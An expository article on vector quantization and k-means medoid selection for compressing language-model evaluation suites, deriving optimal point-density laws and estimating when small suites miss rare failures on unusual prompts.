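# Vector quantization and the rare model failures that representative evaluation prompts miss

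## Representative prompts, vector quantization and rare failures

Developers test language models on evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. A suite stands in for a much larger body of prompts, such as everything users will send to the model. Repeated runs of a big benchmark during development can cost tens of thousands of dollars (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025, *Scales++*), so researchers look for small suites that give nearly the same scores. A common way to build one is to group similar prompts and keep one from each group. The mathematics behind this method is vector quantization, which engineers developed to compress signals such as speech.

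Suppose a company has a log of one million prompts, 300 of which, all of one unusual kind, make the model fail. The company keeps 100 prompts from the log as its suite. If none of the 100 provokes that failure, the company will not see it, even if the suite closely reproduces the model's average score. Vector quantization has a reputation for representing frequent inputs well and rare inputs badly, so it seems to offer a way to predict which failures a small suite will miss. How well this works depends on what "rare" means and on whether failures occur on rare prompts.

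### Prototypes, cells and Lloyd's algorithm

The oldest example of quantization is rounding, as Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, point out. Someone who rounds 2.9 and 3.2 to 3 is using a short list of numbers in place of a continuous range, and accepts a small error each time. Vector quantization extends this to points with several coordinates. The designer picks k points, the prototypes, and replaces every input with the nearest one. The full set of prototypes is the codebook. Inputs that share a nearest prototype form a cell, so k prototypes divide the whole space into k cells. The distance between an input and its prototype, usually squared, is the quantization error. For N inputs xᵢ and prototypes yⱼ, the designer wants the codebook with the smallest average error:

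D = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Finding the best codebook outright is computationally hard, but improving a poor one is easy. Stuart Lloyd of Bell Laboratories presented a way to do it in 1957, which appeared in print 25 years later as Lloyd (1982), *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*. Lloyd was working on a telephone system that transmits only which interval a voltage falls in, so that the receiver has to substitute one fixed voltage for the whole interval. For given intervals, the best substitute is the centre of mass of each. For given substitutes, the best intervals put every voltage with its nearest substitute. Lloyd's algorithm alternates between the two:

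1. Assign every input to its nearest prototype.
2. Move each prototype to the mean of the inputs in its cell.

Suppose two prototypes for the six numbers 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 start at poor positions, 1 and 2. The first cell holds only 1 and the second holds the other five numbers, for a total squared error of 111. Moving the second prototype to the mean of its cell, 5.8, cuts the total to 38.8. Now 2 and 3 are nearer to the first prototype, and reassigning them cuts the total to about 21.5. The prototypes then move to 2 and 8, the total falls to 4, and nothing changes after that.

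Neither step can raise the error. But Lloyd recognised that the procedure may settle on a codebook that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists. Different starting points can therefore lead to different codebooks. Linde, Buzo and Gray (1980), in *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*, extended the method from single voltages to vectors, and from known probability distributions to samples of real data. Statisticians call this procedure k-means. Gray explains in *Vector Quantization* that when it runs on a sample of data, every item counts equally. A kind of input that appears a thousand times therefore has a thousand times the influence of one that appears once.

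### From a codebook to an evaluation suite

Measuring distances between prompts requires turning the text into numbers. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with prompts of similar meaning close together. The company in the example would embed its million prompts and cluster them into 100 cells. The mean of a cell is a point in the embedding space, not text that a language model can take as input, so the company would keep each cell's medoid, the real prompt nearest the middle. It would then run the model on the 100 medoids and average the scores, weighting each score by the share of the million prompts in that medoid's cell.

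Bean and colleagues build their suites in much this way. A language model rates each benchmark item from 0 to 5 on sixteen skills and kinds of knowledge, software compresses the ratings to three dimensions, and k-means picks the items. Their final score blends the cluster-weighted average with a second prediction based on item difficulty. Two earlier methods, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, take their coordinates from the scores of already tested models. Medoids are also used to build new benchmarks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) starts from 2,000 candidate sequences of tool calls for testing AI agents and keeps 50 or 114 medoids. It measures distance as a weighted count of the edits that turn one sequence into another, and the weight for swapping two tools depends on how they are related in meaning.

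Weighting does not correct the estimate when a failure affects only part of a cell. Suppose the 300 failing prompts lie near the edge of a cell that holds 40,000 prompts. The medoid comes from the middle of the cell and has a weight of 0.04. If it passes, the cell's estimated failure rate is zero, and multiplying by the weight still gives zero. If the medoid happens to be one of the 300, the estimated failure rate across all use is at least 4%, although this failure accounts for only 0.03%.

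### The common claim about rare data

Introductions to vector quantization often state that frequent data get low error and rare data get high error. The reason lies in the average that the algorithm minimises. Suppose that one way of placing a spare prototype would cut the squared distance by 0.01 for each of 100,000 common prompts, and another would cut it by 1 for each of ten rare prompts. The first saves 1,000 in total and the second saves 10, so the common prompts get the prototype. (An exact law describes how a large codebook divides its prototypes between dense and sparse regions, and the slogan is only a rough version of it.)

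Linde and colleagues chose to measure average error. They mention the largest error over all inputs as an alternative but set it aside, mainly because the average determined perceived quality in the problems that interested them. The average is sensible for speech, where one badly reproduced instant does little harm, but it is a less obvious choice for a safety test, where the badly represented case may be the one the tester most needs to find.

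"Error" in the common claim means distance to a prototype, not a mistake by the language model. When the coordinates come from the prompt text, the calculation doesn't use the model's responses. The model can answer a rare prompt well even if that prompt is far from its prototype, and it can fail on a common prompt very close to a medoid that it passes.

Some direct evidence suggests that closeness between prompts is a weak guide to model behaviour. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) shrank several benchmarks using prompt embeddings, then paired each dropped prompt with the nearest one they had kept. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, model outcomes (right or wrong) agreed within 64.2% of these pairs, compared with 64.0% of control pairs of the same category and difficulty.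 Closeness therefore added almost no information beyond category and difficulty, though the result might differ for dangerous requests. Kjorvezir and colleagues also warn that aggressive pruning may drop rare but important capabilities, which would matter particularly for safety testing, but they did not measure that effect.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because the prompt is of a kind that seldom occurs in use (a rare prompt) or because the model seldom gives that response, possibly to a very ordinary prompt (a rare output). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that most safety evaluations explore the distribution of inputs that lead to harm but neglect the distribution of outputs that a model gives to any one input, because they sample only one or a few responses to each prompt.

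A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the failure. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same prompt. In one experiment, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) sampled 100, or sometimes 500, responses to each query about a dangerous substance and measured the share that contained a keyword specific to that substance.

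Two different failures can each appear in one response out of 10,000 across all use. In the first, one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail every time. In the second, a tenth of all prompts are of an everyday kind on which the model fails once in 1,000 responses. A tester who draws prompts at random and samples one response to each is equally likely to see either failure. A fixed suite of 100 medoids will probably contain some of the everyday prompts, so someone who runs it often enough should eventually see the second failure. If no medoid provokes the first failure, however, no number of runs will reveal it. Vector quantization is a theory of how to choose inputs, so the common claim about rare data applies only to the first failure.

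Published results sometimes blur the distinction between how many prompts can produce a harmful response and how many responses are harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted only how many prompts produced a harmful one. The result supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. It isn't enough to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

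### The arithmetic of missing a failure

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from the distribution of prompts the model receives in use, and samples one response to each. If the model fails at an overall rate e, each test passes with probability 1 − e, and all n pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 tests all pass | Chance that 1,000 tests all pass |
|---|---|---|
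| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A random sample of 100 of the company's million prompts has a 97% chance of missing all 300 failing ones, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance. So a small suite will usually miss a failure this rare even without clustering. Vector quantization helps explain these misses only if medoids miss such failures more often than random prompts do, or miss different ones.

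The same formula shows how much a clean run can establish. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n when e is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 100 random tests therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and zero in 1,000 gives about 0.3%. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, where a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A clean run provides very little evidence about rarer failures. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests is 0.77 times as likely to have a clean run as a model that fails half as often, so the result hardly helps distinguish them.

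Both rules assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that passes one variant tends to pass the rest. Under Kaur's approximate correction, 100 prompts made up of ten variants of each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.1 among the variants of each template, carry about as much information as 53 independent prompts.

Another problem is that medoids are not random draws. Kaur stresses that a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the distribution that the test prompts came from. A company whose 100 medoids all pass cannot apply the 3% bound to its million prompts, because the failures could all lie away from the centers of the cells.

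The formula also applies to repeated responses to a single prompt, with the elicitation probability p in place of e. A prompt with p = 1% produces no failures in five responses 95% of the time, and none in 150 responses 22% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared five and 150 responses per prompt on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was nearly the same (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Some of the increase may come from errors by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses, since one false alarm in 150 responses is enough to mark a prompt as failing. Still, a suite can estimate the average failure rate well and miss half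 of the prompts that deeper sampling would flag.

### Inverse-probability weighting

A tester worried about rare prompts can test more of them than their frequency would justify and correct for it afterwards. Inverse-probability weighting corrects by dividing each result by its prompt's chance of being selected. The survey statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced an estimator of this kind in 1952. Suppose the million prompts consist of 990,000 common ones and 10,000 rare ones, and the tester draws 50 at random from each group. Five of the rare prompts fail and none of the common ones do. Each rare prompt had a 1 in 200 chance of selection, so each one tested stands for 200 rare prompts.

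- Without weights: 5 failures in 100 tests = 5%.
- With weights: 5 failures × 200 = 1,000 prompts in 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

The weighted figure is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate over many repeated draws. But each common prompt now stands for 19,800 others, so a failure on just one would add almost two percentage points to the estimate.

Cell weights, like inverse-probability weights, let one prompt represent many. But a medoid is chosen for its position, so the other prompts in its cell had no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that. If the company instead drew one prompt at random from each cell, the cell weights would be proper inverse-probability weights and the estimate would be unbiased.

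## How an optimal codebook divides its prototypes between common and rare inputs

Medoids can miss rare failures more often than randomly drawn prompts do only if the two tend to lie in different places. For very large codebooks, mathematicians know where the best possible prototypes lie. Rare inputs are further from their prototypes than common inputs are, as is commonly claimed, but they also have more prototypes per input than common inputs have, and more than a random sample would give them.

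In this theory, an input is rare if the data density p(x) is low at its position x in the space of prompt representations, meaning that few other inputs lie near it. The 300 failing prompts in the company's log make up only 0.03% of the million, but if they are all variants of one template, they may form a small, dense clump, in which case they count as common. They count as rare only if they are thinly scattered.

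The point density λ(x) is the share of the codebook's prototypes per unit of volume near x. In a random sample of the data, λ matches the data density p on average. The effective dimension d, the number of independent directions in which prompts vary, also matters. If prompts vary in only ten such directions, d is 10 even when the embedding has 1,000 coordinates.

### Deriving the point density

The shortest route to the result is an argument by the Bell Laboratories engineer Allen Gersho. Gersho (1979), in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*, assumes that the codebook is so large that p hardly changes within a cell. Near x there are kλ(x) prototypes per unit of volume, so each cell has a volume of about 1/(kλ(x)). The width of a cell grows as the d-th root of its volume. If error means distance to the power r (r = 2 for k-means), then the average error in a cell grows as its volume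 to the power r/d:

error near x ≈ C · (kλ(x))^(−r/d)

The constant C depends on the shape of the cells, not on the data. Averaging over all inputs gives the quantity to minimise:

D ≈ C · k^(−r/d) · ∫ p(x) λ(x)^(−r/d) dx

The total of λ is fixed at 1, so extra prototypes in one place have to come from another. At the minimum, moving a few prototypes between any two places must leave D unchanged to a first approximation. The saving from a little extra λ at x is proportional to p(x) · λ(x)^(−(d+r)/d), so this product must be the same everywhere. Solving for λ gives the point density of an optimal codebook:

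λ(x) ∝ p(x)^(d/(d+r))

Gersho reached the same answer with Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on integrals of products. Gray and Neuhoff point out that in the one-dimensional case, this method has the advantage of showing that the minimum is global.

Putting this λ back into the formula for D gives the smallest achievable error, a result known as Zador's theorem:

D ≈ C · k^(−r/d) · (∫ p(x)^(d/(d+r)) dx)^((d+r)/d)

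Because the error scales as k^(−r/d), enlarging the codebook reduces it only slowly in high dimensions. Doubling k cuts the squared error by 75% when d = 1, but by less than 3% when d = 50.

Suppose the data lie on a line, in two regions that are each 1 unit wide, and the dense region holds 1,000 times as many inputs as the sparse one. With squared error, the exponent d/(d+r) is 1/3, so the dense region should have 1,000^(1/3) = 10 times as many prototypes. An optimal codebook of 110 prototypes therefore has 100 in the dense region and 10 in the sparse one.

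The cells are 0.01 wide in the dense region and 0.1 wide in the sparse region. The mean squared error in an evenly filled cell of width w is w²/12, so it is 100 times as high in the sparse region. Yet moving one prototype from either region to the other would raise the average error over all inputs by about 0.3%. A random sample of 110 inputs would contain 0.11 from the sparse region on average, and about 90% of such samples would contain none.

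### What was heuristic and what was proved

The one-dimensional version came out of work on digital telephony. In 1948 W. R. Bennett derived an integral for the error of a quantizer with many levels. Panter and Dite used similar approximations in 1951 to find the smallest achievable error. Lloyd, apparently unaware of Bennett's work, rederived both results in 1957 in terms of point density, which Gray and Neuhoff consider a critical step towards the vector version.

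Paul Zador extended the theory to vectors in the 1960s, in a doctoral thesis and an unpublished Bell Laboratories memorandum. He proved the limiting error formula, whose constant does not depend on the data density, in *Asymptotic quantization error of continuous signals and the quantization dimension* (Zador, 1982). That same year, Bucklew and Wise published their own treatment for distance raised to any power r.

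Gersho acknowledged that his derivation is heuristic. It replaces sums with integrals and ignores the unbounded cells at the edge of the data. It also rests on a conjecture that, for evenly spread data, nearly all the cells of a large optimal codebook are copies of a single shape. On a line, the shape is an interval. In the plane, it is a regular hexagon, as the mathematician László Fejes Tóth had shown. In three dimensions, Gersho thought the truncated octahedron, a solid with six square and eight hexagonal faces, was very likely the best. The shape affects only the constant C, so an error in this conjecture would not change how prototypes divide between dense and sparse regions.

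Dereich and Vormoor (2010), in *The high resolution vector quantization problem with Orlicz norm distortion*, credit the conjecture about point density to Lloyd and Gersho, and the first rigorous proofs to Bucklew in 1984. A monograph by Graf and Luschgy (2000) contains a general version of the theorem. As the codebook size k grows, the share of an optimal codebook's prototypes in any fixed region, whether its inputs are common or rare, approaches the share that the formula predicts, provided the region's boundary is not pathological.

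### Higher error, but more prototypes per input

The 100-fold difference in the example comes from a general formula. Compare two regions, one with a data density R times that of the other. With squared error, an optimal codebook has R^(d/(d+2)) times as many prototypes per unit of volume in the dense region. The error then differs by a factor of

R^(2/(d+2))

in favour of the dense region. The number of prototypes per input differs by exactly the same factor, but in favour of the sparse region. In a random sample the number of prototypes per input is the same everywhere on average, so this factor also measures how far an optimal codebook departs from random sampling.

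Yukich (2008) proved in *Limit Theorems for Multi-Dimensional Random Quantizers* that the local error of a codebook made of independent random draws also varies as the point density to the power −r/d. If the draws come from the data, squared error in the sparse region is higher by a factor of R^(2/d). The table shows both factors for a region 1,000 times sparser than another.

| Dimension d | Optimal codebook: extra squared error in the sparse region, and extra prototypes per input | Random sample: extra squared error in the sparse region |
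|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 4.0 times |
| 50 | 1.30 times | 1.32 times |

Rare inputs do have higher error under an optimal codebook, as is commonly claimed, but quantization doesn't neglect them compared with random sampling. In one dimension, a random sample of the same large size represents rare inputs far worse than the codebook does. By 50 dimensions, the two methods represent them almost equally well. A thousandfold drop in density then makes random prototypes only about 15% more distant, so moving prototypes into sparse regions gains very little.

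Prototypes would match the density of the data if the exponent were 1, but d/(d+2) approaches 1 only as d goes to infinity. Descriptions of vector quantization sometimes overlook this and state that the two match. Krishna, Mak and Joseph (2019) demonstrated the mismatch in *Distributional Clustering* by running k-means with 100 centres on 100,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. The centres had much heavier tails than the data.

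This follows from the formula, because the cube root of a normal density is proportional to another normal density with three times the variance. About 25% of the centres in a large codebook should therefore lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.6% of the data. The centres' variance in each direction would be only 1.2 times that of the data in ten dimensions, and 1.04 times in 50 dimensions.

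Krishna and colleagues consider this a defect because treating the centres as a miniature copy of the data gives biased results. They add that clustering around medoids does not preserve the distribution either. The bias matters less for a tester who averages scores with cell weights, since each prototype in a sparse region counts for fewer inputs. A tester looking for rare failures benefits from the heavier tails.

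Careful placement also does little to reduce a large codebook's average error when the dimension d is high. Suppose a tester draws prototypes at random from the optimal point density instead of optimising their positions. Comparing Yukich's formula with Gersho's lower bound for the best codebook shows that the average squared error is then six times the optimum on a line, but at most about 10% above it in ten dimensions and 2% in 50.

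### Equal error in every cell

In the two-region example, each of the ten cells in the sparse region contributes as much to the total error as a cell in the dense region. A dense cell holds 100 times as many inputs, but its squared error per input is 100 times lower.

The general formula also implies that every cell in an optimal codebook contributes the same amount to the average error, about 1/k of the total. A cell of volume V contains a share pV of the inputs, and their typical error is about C · V^(r/d), so the cell contributes about C · p · V^(1+r/d). In an optimal codebook V is proportional to p^(−d/(d+r)), which makes V^(1+r/d) proportional to 1/p, and the p cancels. Panter and Dite found this result for one dimension and Fejes Tóth for two, and Gersho's argument extends it to any number of dimensions.

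The exact result is harder to prove. In *The Local Quantization Behavior of Absolutely Continuous Probabilities*, Graf, Luschgy and Pagès (2012) proved a weaker version for a large class of distributions, including normal ones. Within any bounded region, once k is large enough, each cell's contribution stays between two fixed multiples of the average contribution, which is 1/k of the total error. They noted that the exact version, in which the ratio of every contribution to that average tends to 1, had been proved only for certain families of one-dimensional distributions.

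Graf and colleagues also bounded each cell's share of the inputs. Their bounds agree with the heuristic prediction that this share varies as p^(r/(d+r)) divided by k. In a suite of medoids, each medoid's weight is its cell's share. With squared error and a thousandfold difference in density, a medoid in the dense region would have 100 times the weight of one in the sparse region if d = 1, but only 1.3 times if d = 50.

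Cells that contribute equally to the average error can still represent individual inputs with different accuracy. A sparse cell can be wide because few inputs fall in it and incur the larger error. But an optimal codebook's error on any one rare input is limited. For the same class of distributions, Graf and colleagues proved that the distance from an input x to its nearest prototype is at most a constant times k^(−1/d) · p(x)^(−1/(d+r)), once k is large enough for the region in question. With squared error in ten dimensions, a thousandfold drop in density raises this limit by a factor of only 1.8.

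### How far out the prototypes reach

The densities describe where most prototypes lie, but a tester may care most about the outermost ones. Pagès and Sagna (2012), in *Asymptotics of the maximal radius of an L^r-optimal sequence of quantizers*, studied how far the outermost prototype of an optimal codebook lies from the origin.

Their clearest case is the exponential distribution, whose density a·e^(−ax) falls by a factor of e with each extra distance of 1/a. The outermost prototype lies at

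((r + 1)/a) · log k + a constant

where log is the natural logarithm. The largest of k random draws lies on average at (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/a, which is close to (log k)/a. With squared error, the optimal codebook therefore reaches about three times as far as a random sample of the same size.

Pagès and Sagna also give an exact recursion for the positions of the prototypes. For k = 100 and squared error, the outermost prototype is at about 13.7/a, while the largest of 100 random draws averages 5.2/a. The outermost cell holds only about three inputs in a million. The mean squared error there is 1/a², against roughly 0.000075/a² in the cell nearest zero, which holds 3% of all inputs, so the two cells contribute similar amounts to the total error. In this one-dimensional case, minimising average error leads to a prototype for inputs so rare that a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain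 none of them.

The difference is greater for distributions with heavier tails. In a Pareto distribution with index γ, the chance of a value above x falls as x^(−γ). The outermost of k prototypes moves out as k^((r+1)/(γ−r)) if γ > r, while the largest of k random draws grows as k^(1/γ). With squared error (r = 2) and γ = 4, the outermost prototype moves out as k^1.5 and the largest draw grows as k^0.25.

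In d dimensions, Pagès and Sagna obtained bounds for densities whose tails fall roughly as e^(−θ|x|^κ). This family includes the exponential (κ = 1) and the normal (κ = 2). For large k, the distance of the outermost prototype lies between

((1 + r/d) · log k / θ)^(1/κ)

and twice that value. They proved that the lower bound gives the exact growth rate when d = 1 and r is at least 1, and conjectured that it does so in every dimension. The largest of k random draws grows as (log k / θ)^(1/κ), so the factor (1 + r/d) measures the extra reach. For exponential tails and squared error, the lower bound is three times the random distance on a line, 1.2 times in ten dimensions and 1.04 times in 50.

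One of their proofs shows that, for tails of this kind, the outermost of k optimal prototypes lies at least about as far out as the largest of k^(1+r/d) random draws. With squared error and 100 prototypes, the formula gives a million draws in one dimension, about 250 in ten dimensions, and about 120 in 50 dimensions. These bounds describe the limit of large k, so the figures for high dimensions illustrate the trend and are not predictions for a codebook of 100.

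### Changing the power r

Squared error sets r = 2 in the exponent d/(d+r), and other values of r would divide the prototypes differently. As r approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1 and the density of the prototypes matches that of the data. Krishna and colleagues propose a clustering method based on this limit, for analysts who want a small set of points distributed like the full dataset. As r grows, the exponent approaches zero and the density of the data has less effect on where the prototypes go. If the data occupy a bounded region, the codebook approaches even coverage of it.

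The table shows this for two regions in ten dimensions, one of them 1,000 times as dense as the other.

| Power r | Prototypes per unit of volume, dense region relative to sparse | Typical distance to a prototype, sparse region relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1,000 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 (k-means) | 316 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 32 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |

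A high power r makes a few large errors outweigh many small ones. One input at distance 2 adds as much to the total error as four inputs at distance 1 when r = 2, and as much as 1,024 when r = 10. In the limit only the largest error counts, an alternative that Linde and colleagues mentioned but set aside. Krishna and colleagues saw the effect of raising the power in codebooks of only 30 centres for normal data, where the distribution of centres developed heavier tails. A tester could use a higher r to get more rare prompts into a suite. But r has to be large compared with d to make much difference, and the medoids would still depend only on the positions of prompts, not on where the model fails.

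Dereich and Vormoor studied penalties that are not simple powers of the distance. For example, a penalty of e^t − 1 for a distance t is nearly equal to t when t is small, but grows exponentially when t is large. In a large enough codebook almost all distances are small, so the optimal point density approaches the one for r = 1 despite the exponential growth. They warn that a codebook of moderate size built from this limiting density may perform badly, because some of its distances are still large.

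Measuring each distance relative to a scale that shrinks as the codebook improves ensures that the steep part of the penalty continues to matter. For data from a standard normal distribution, the resulting point density falls as 1/x² far from the centre, much more slowly than the e^(−x²/6) decay under squared error.

### Conditions for the result

The proofs of all these laws let the number of prototypes k go to infinity while the dimension d stays fixed, and in high dimensions a suite of 100 prompts may be far from that limit. In Krishna and colleagues' method, r is close to zero, so a large codebook matches the density of the data, but they found that the centres moved towards the dense regions as they reduced the number of centres.

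The data also need a smooth enough density. In Zador's theorem, inputs at single points or on surfaces of lower dimension do not affect the limit. For example, a prompt that appears 10,000 times word for word needs only one prototype, which reproduces it perfectly. The tails must also be thin enough that the average of the distance from the origin raised to some power slightly above r is finite. Real prompt logs are finite and full of near-duplicates, so a smooth density is at best an approximation.

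The laws describe the best possible codebook, but Lloyd's algorithm may settle on a worse one. Gray and Neuhoff cite a 1964 proof by Fleischer that in one dimension, if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution, there is only one local optimum, so Lloyd's algorithm finds the best codebook. *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (2024) describes a hierarchical form of k-means, which splits the data into clusters and then splits each cluster again. This generally gives a different codebook from a single run of k-means with the same number of prototypes, because inputs cannot move between branches.

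This guarantee does not extend to data in separate clusters. Suppose a gap ten units wide separates the two regions in the earlier example, and Lloyd's algorithm starts from 110 randomly drawn inputs. In more than 99% of runs, at most one starting point lies in the sparse region. If none does, the nearest prototype from the dense region moves across the gap, because the distant inputs in its cell pull its mean towards them. Once one prototype is in the sparse region, it is the nearest to every input there, so no others cross. The algorithm stops with one prototype in the sparse region instead of ten. The mean squared error there is 100 times that of the optimal codebook, and the average over all the data is about ten times as high. Restarting would rarely help, because a new random sample would also be very unlikely to contain more than one sparse input.

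## What the theory predicts a small suite will leave out

The laws for large codebooks describe how densely prototypes fill a region. A company with a suite of 100 medoids may want to know whether a particular kind of unusual prompt has its own medoid. The same trade-off between common and rare prompts gives a rough answer, which depends on how many prompts of that kind there are and how far they are from other prompts.

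### A threshold in size and distance

Suppose a group makes up a share e of all prompts and lies at distance D from the nearest prototype, and its width is small compared with D. A prototype in the middle of the group would remove nearly all of the group's error, cutting the average squared error by about e × D². Because the number of prototypes is fixed, an optimal codebook gives the group its own prototype only if e × D² exceeds the increase in average squared error from removing the least useful existing one.

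Weiss (2026) proved in *Small Is Not Dead* that deleting a prototype at the mean of its cell raises the total squared error by at most the number of inputs in the cell times the squared distance to the nearest other prototype. The increase is close to that limit when the cell's inputs are close together and far from every other prototype.

Zador's theorem gives an estimate of the least useful prototype's value. Let S be the spread of the data, defined as the root-mean-square distance of prompts from their overall mean. A single prototype at the mean has an average squared error of S², and the error of a large codebook falls as k^(−2/d), so a rough formula for the error with k prototypes is S² · k^(−2/d). Its slope gives the value of the last prototype, and the condition becomes

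e · D² > (2/d) · S² · k^(−1−2/d)

With an effective dimension of 10 and 100 prototypes, the right-hand side is about 0.0008 S². To reach the threshold, a group at distance 2S needs a share of about 2 in 10,000, and a group at distance 0.7S needs about 16 in 10,000. For groups exactly at the threshold, the table shows what a random sample of 100 prompts would catch.

| Suite size | Threshold share, D = 2S | Chance that a random sample includes the group | Threshold share, D = 0.7S | Chance that a random sample includes the group |
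|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 86 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 100 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 16 in 10,000 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.4 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 3.1 in 10,000 | 12% |

An optimal codebook always includes a prototype for a group just above the threshold, even though a random sample would usually miss that group. It never includes one for a group just below the threshold, which a random sample would still pick up occasionally.

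This illustrative calculation assumes that the codebook is optimal, that the group is tight and too small to affect the rest of the codebook, and that the formula for large codebooks works for k = 100. The constant is also approximate. For normally distributed data in ten dimensions, Zador's formula gives a threshold about a third higher.

Part of the argument is rigorous for codebooks of any size. Suppose a point x lies at distance D from an optimal codebook, and a share e of inputs lies within bD of x, where b is less than 1/2. For squared error, Graf and colleagues proved that allowing one more prototype reduces the error by at least e · (1/4 − b²) · D². The factor of 1/4 is conservative for a tight group. If the new prototype is placed at x, every input in the group is within bD of it and was at least (1 − b)D from every existing prototype, so the error falls by at least (1 − 2b) · e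 · D².

Graf and colleagues also proved that the gain from one more prototype shrinks in proportion to k^(−1−2/d), up to constant factors. They only conjectured the exact limit. (Their paper prints its leading factor as d/r, but it has to be r/d for the successive gains to add up to the total error.)

### How far away unusual prompts are

The threshold depends strongly on D, and 2S is an extreme value for D. In any dataset, the root-mean-square distance between two randomly chosen prompts is about 1.4S, so a group at 2S is further from its nearest prototype than two random prompts typically are from each other.

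Weiss measured comparable distances while testing software that deletes small clusters. On two collections of image embeddings, the squared distance from a small cluster's centre to the nearest other centre was at most about 2.5 times the mean squared error. In the example with ten dimensions and 100 prototypes, that ratio corresponds to a D of about S. The threshold share is then 8 in 10,000, and a random sample has an 8% chance of including the group. But the codebooks in that test had 16,384 centres, and the measurements covered only groups that already had their own centre. Some tables of other data, such as network connection records, contained small clusters that were far more distant.

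If the company's 300 failing prompts form a tight group, they get a prototype only when D exceeds about 1.6S. At the distances Weiss found for image embeddings, they would not get one, and a random sample of 100 would nearly always miss them too.

The size of the pool also matters. A single odd prompt in a pool of one million would need to lie about 28S away to get a prototype, because its share of the pool is only one in a million. In a pool of 2,000, the same prompt would need to lie only about 1.3S away. Some medoids from a small pool can therefore be isolated oddities, including garbled text.

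With very few prototypes, a small group has to compete with the first large divisions of the common prompts. Yudong He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, shows this for two clusters of N₁ and N₂ inputs with means μ₁ and μ₂. Minimising the squared error is the same as maximising

N₁ · N₂ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

For a fixed distance between the means, this product is largest when the clusters are equal in size, so k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. This is known as the uniform effect. Suppose 99% of inputs fill an interval one unit wide and the other 1% sit at a single point. With two prototypes, the best codebook divides the interval in half unless the small group lies more than about 2.8 units from the interval's centre.

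Extra prototypes can solve this problem. In an example from *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means with three centres did not recover one large group and two small ones. With six centres, it found both small groups and split the large one into four.

### Failures inside a cell

A cell that has its own prototype can still contain failures that the suite misses. Suppose a cell holds 1% of the company's prompts and the model fails on 2% of the prompts in that cell, or 0.02% of all prompts. The prototype either passes or fails, so the suite's estimate of these failures is either zero or far too high, at 1% of all prompts.

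If failing prompts are as likely as any others in the cell to be the medoid, the suite misses this failure 98% of the time, and so does a random sample of 100 prompts from the whole log. Clustering matters only if the failing prompts are unusually placed within the cell. Medoids come from the middle, so they are more likely than random prompts to catch failures there and less likely to catch failures near the edge. If 2% of the prompts in each of the 100 cells fail, the chance that every medoid passes is only about 13%, because each of the 100 medoids could expose the problem.

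Prompts that call for different responses can share a cell. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models with controlled edits to sentences, and the models failed in about 29% of cases where the edit negated the meaning. "Which of these medicines are safe to take together?" and "Which of these medicines are not safe to take together?" might therefore have the same medoid.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that word overlap can explain much of this effect. In all 180 cases of an initial comparison, small edits that reversed a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than faithful restatements did, but the restatements shared far fewer words with the original. In a design that controlled for overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore respond to meaning, but a one-word change may still be too small to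 move a prompt into another cell.

Outcomes can also differ between prompts that mean the same thing. *PSF-Med* (2026) asked models questions about medical images, then reworded the questions without changing their clinical meaning. On the 500 questions where models had changed their answers most often, rewording changed the answer 19.3% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because of that selection, these rates overstate how often rewording changes the answers to ordinary questions.

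### When nearby prompts have similar scores

A weighted suite gives an accurate average if scores change slowly from one prompt to the next. Let f(x) be the model's score on prompt x, and suppose that the scores of any two prompts differ by at most L times the distance between them. Each prompt's score then differs from its prototype's score by at most L times the distance to the prototype. Averaging over all prompts gives

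|true mean − weighted prototype mean| ≤ L × average distance to a prototype

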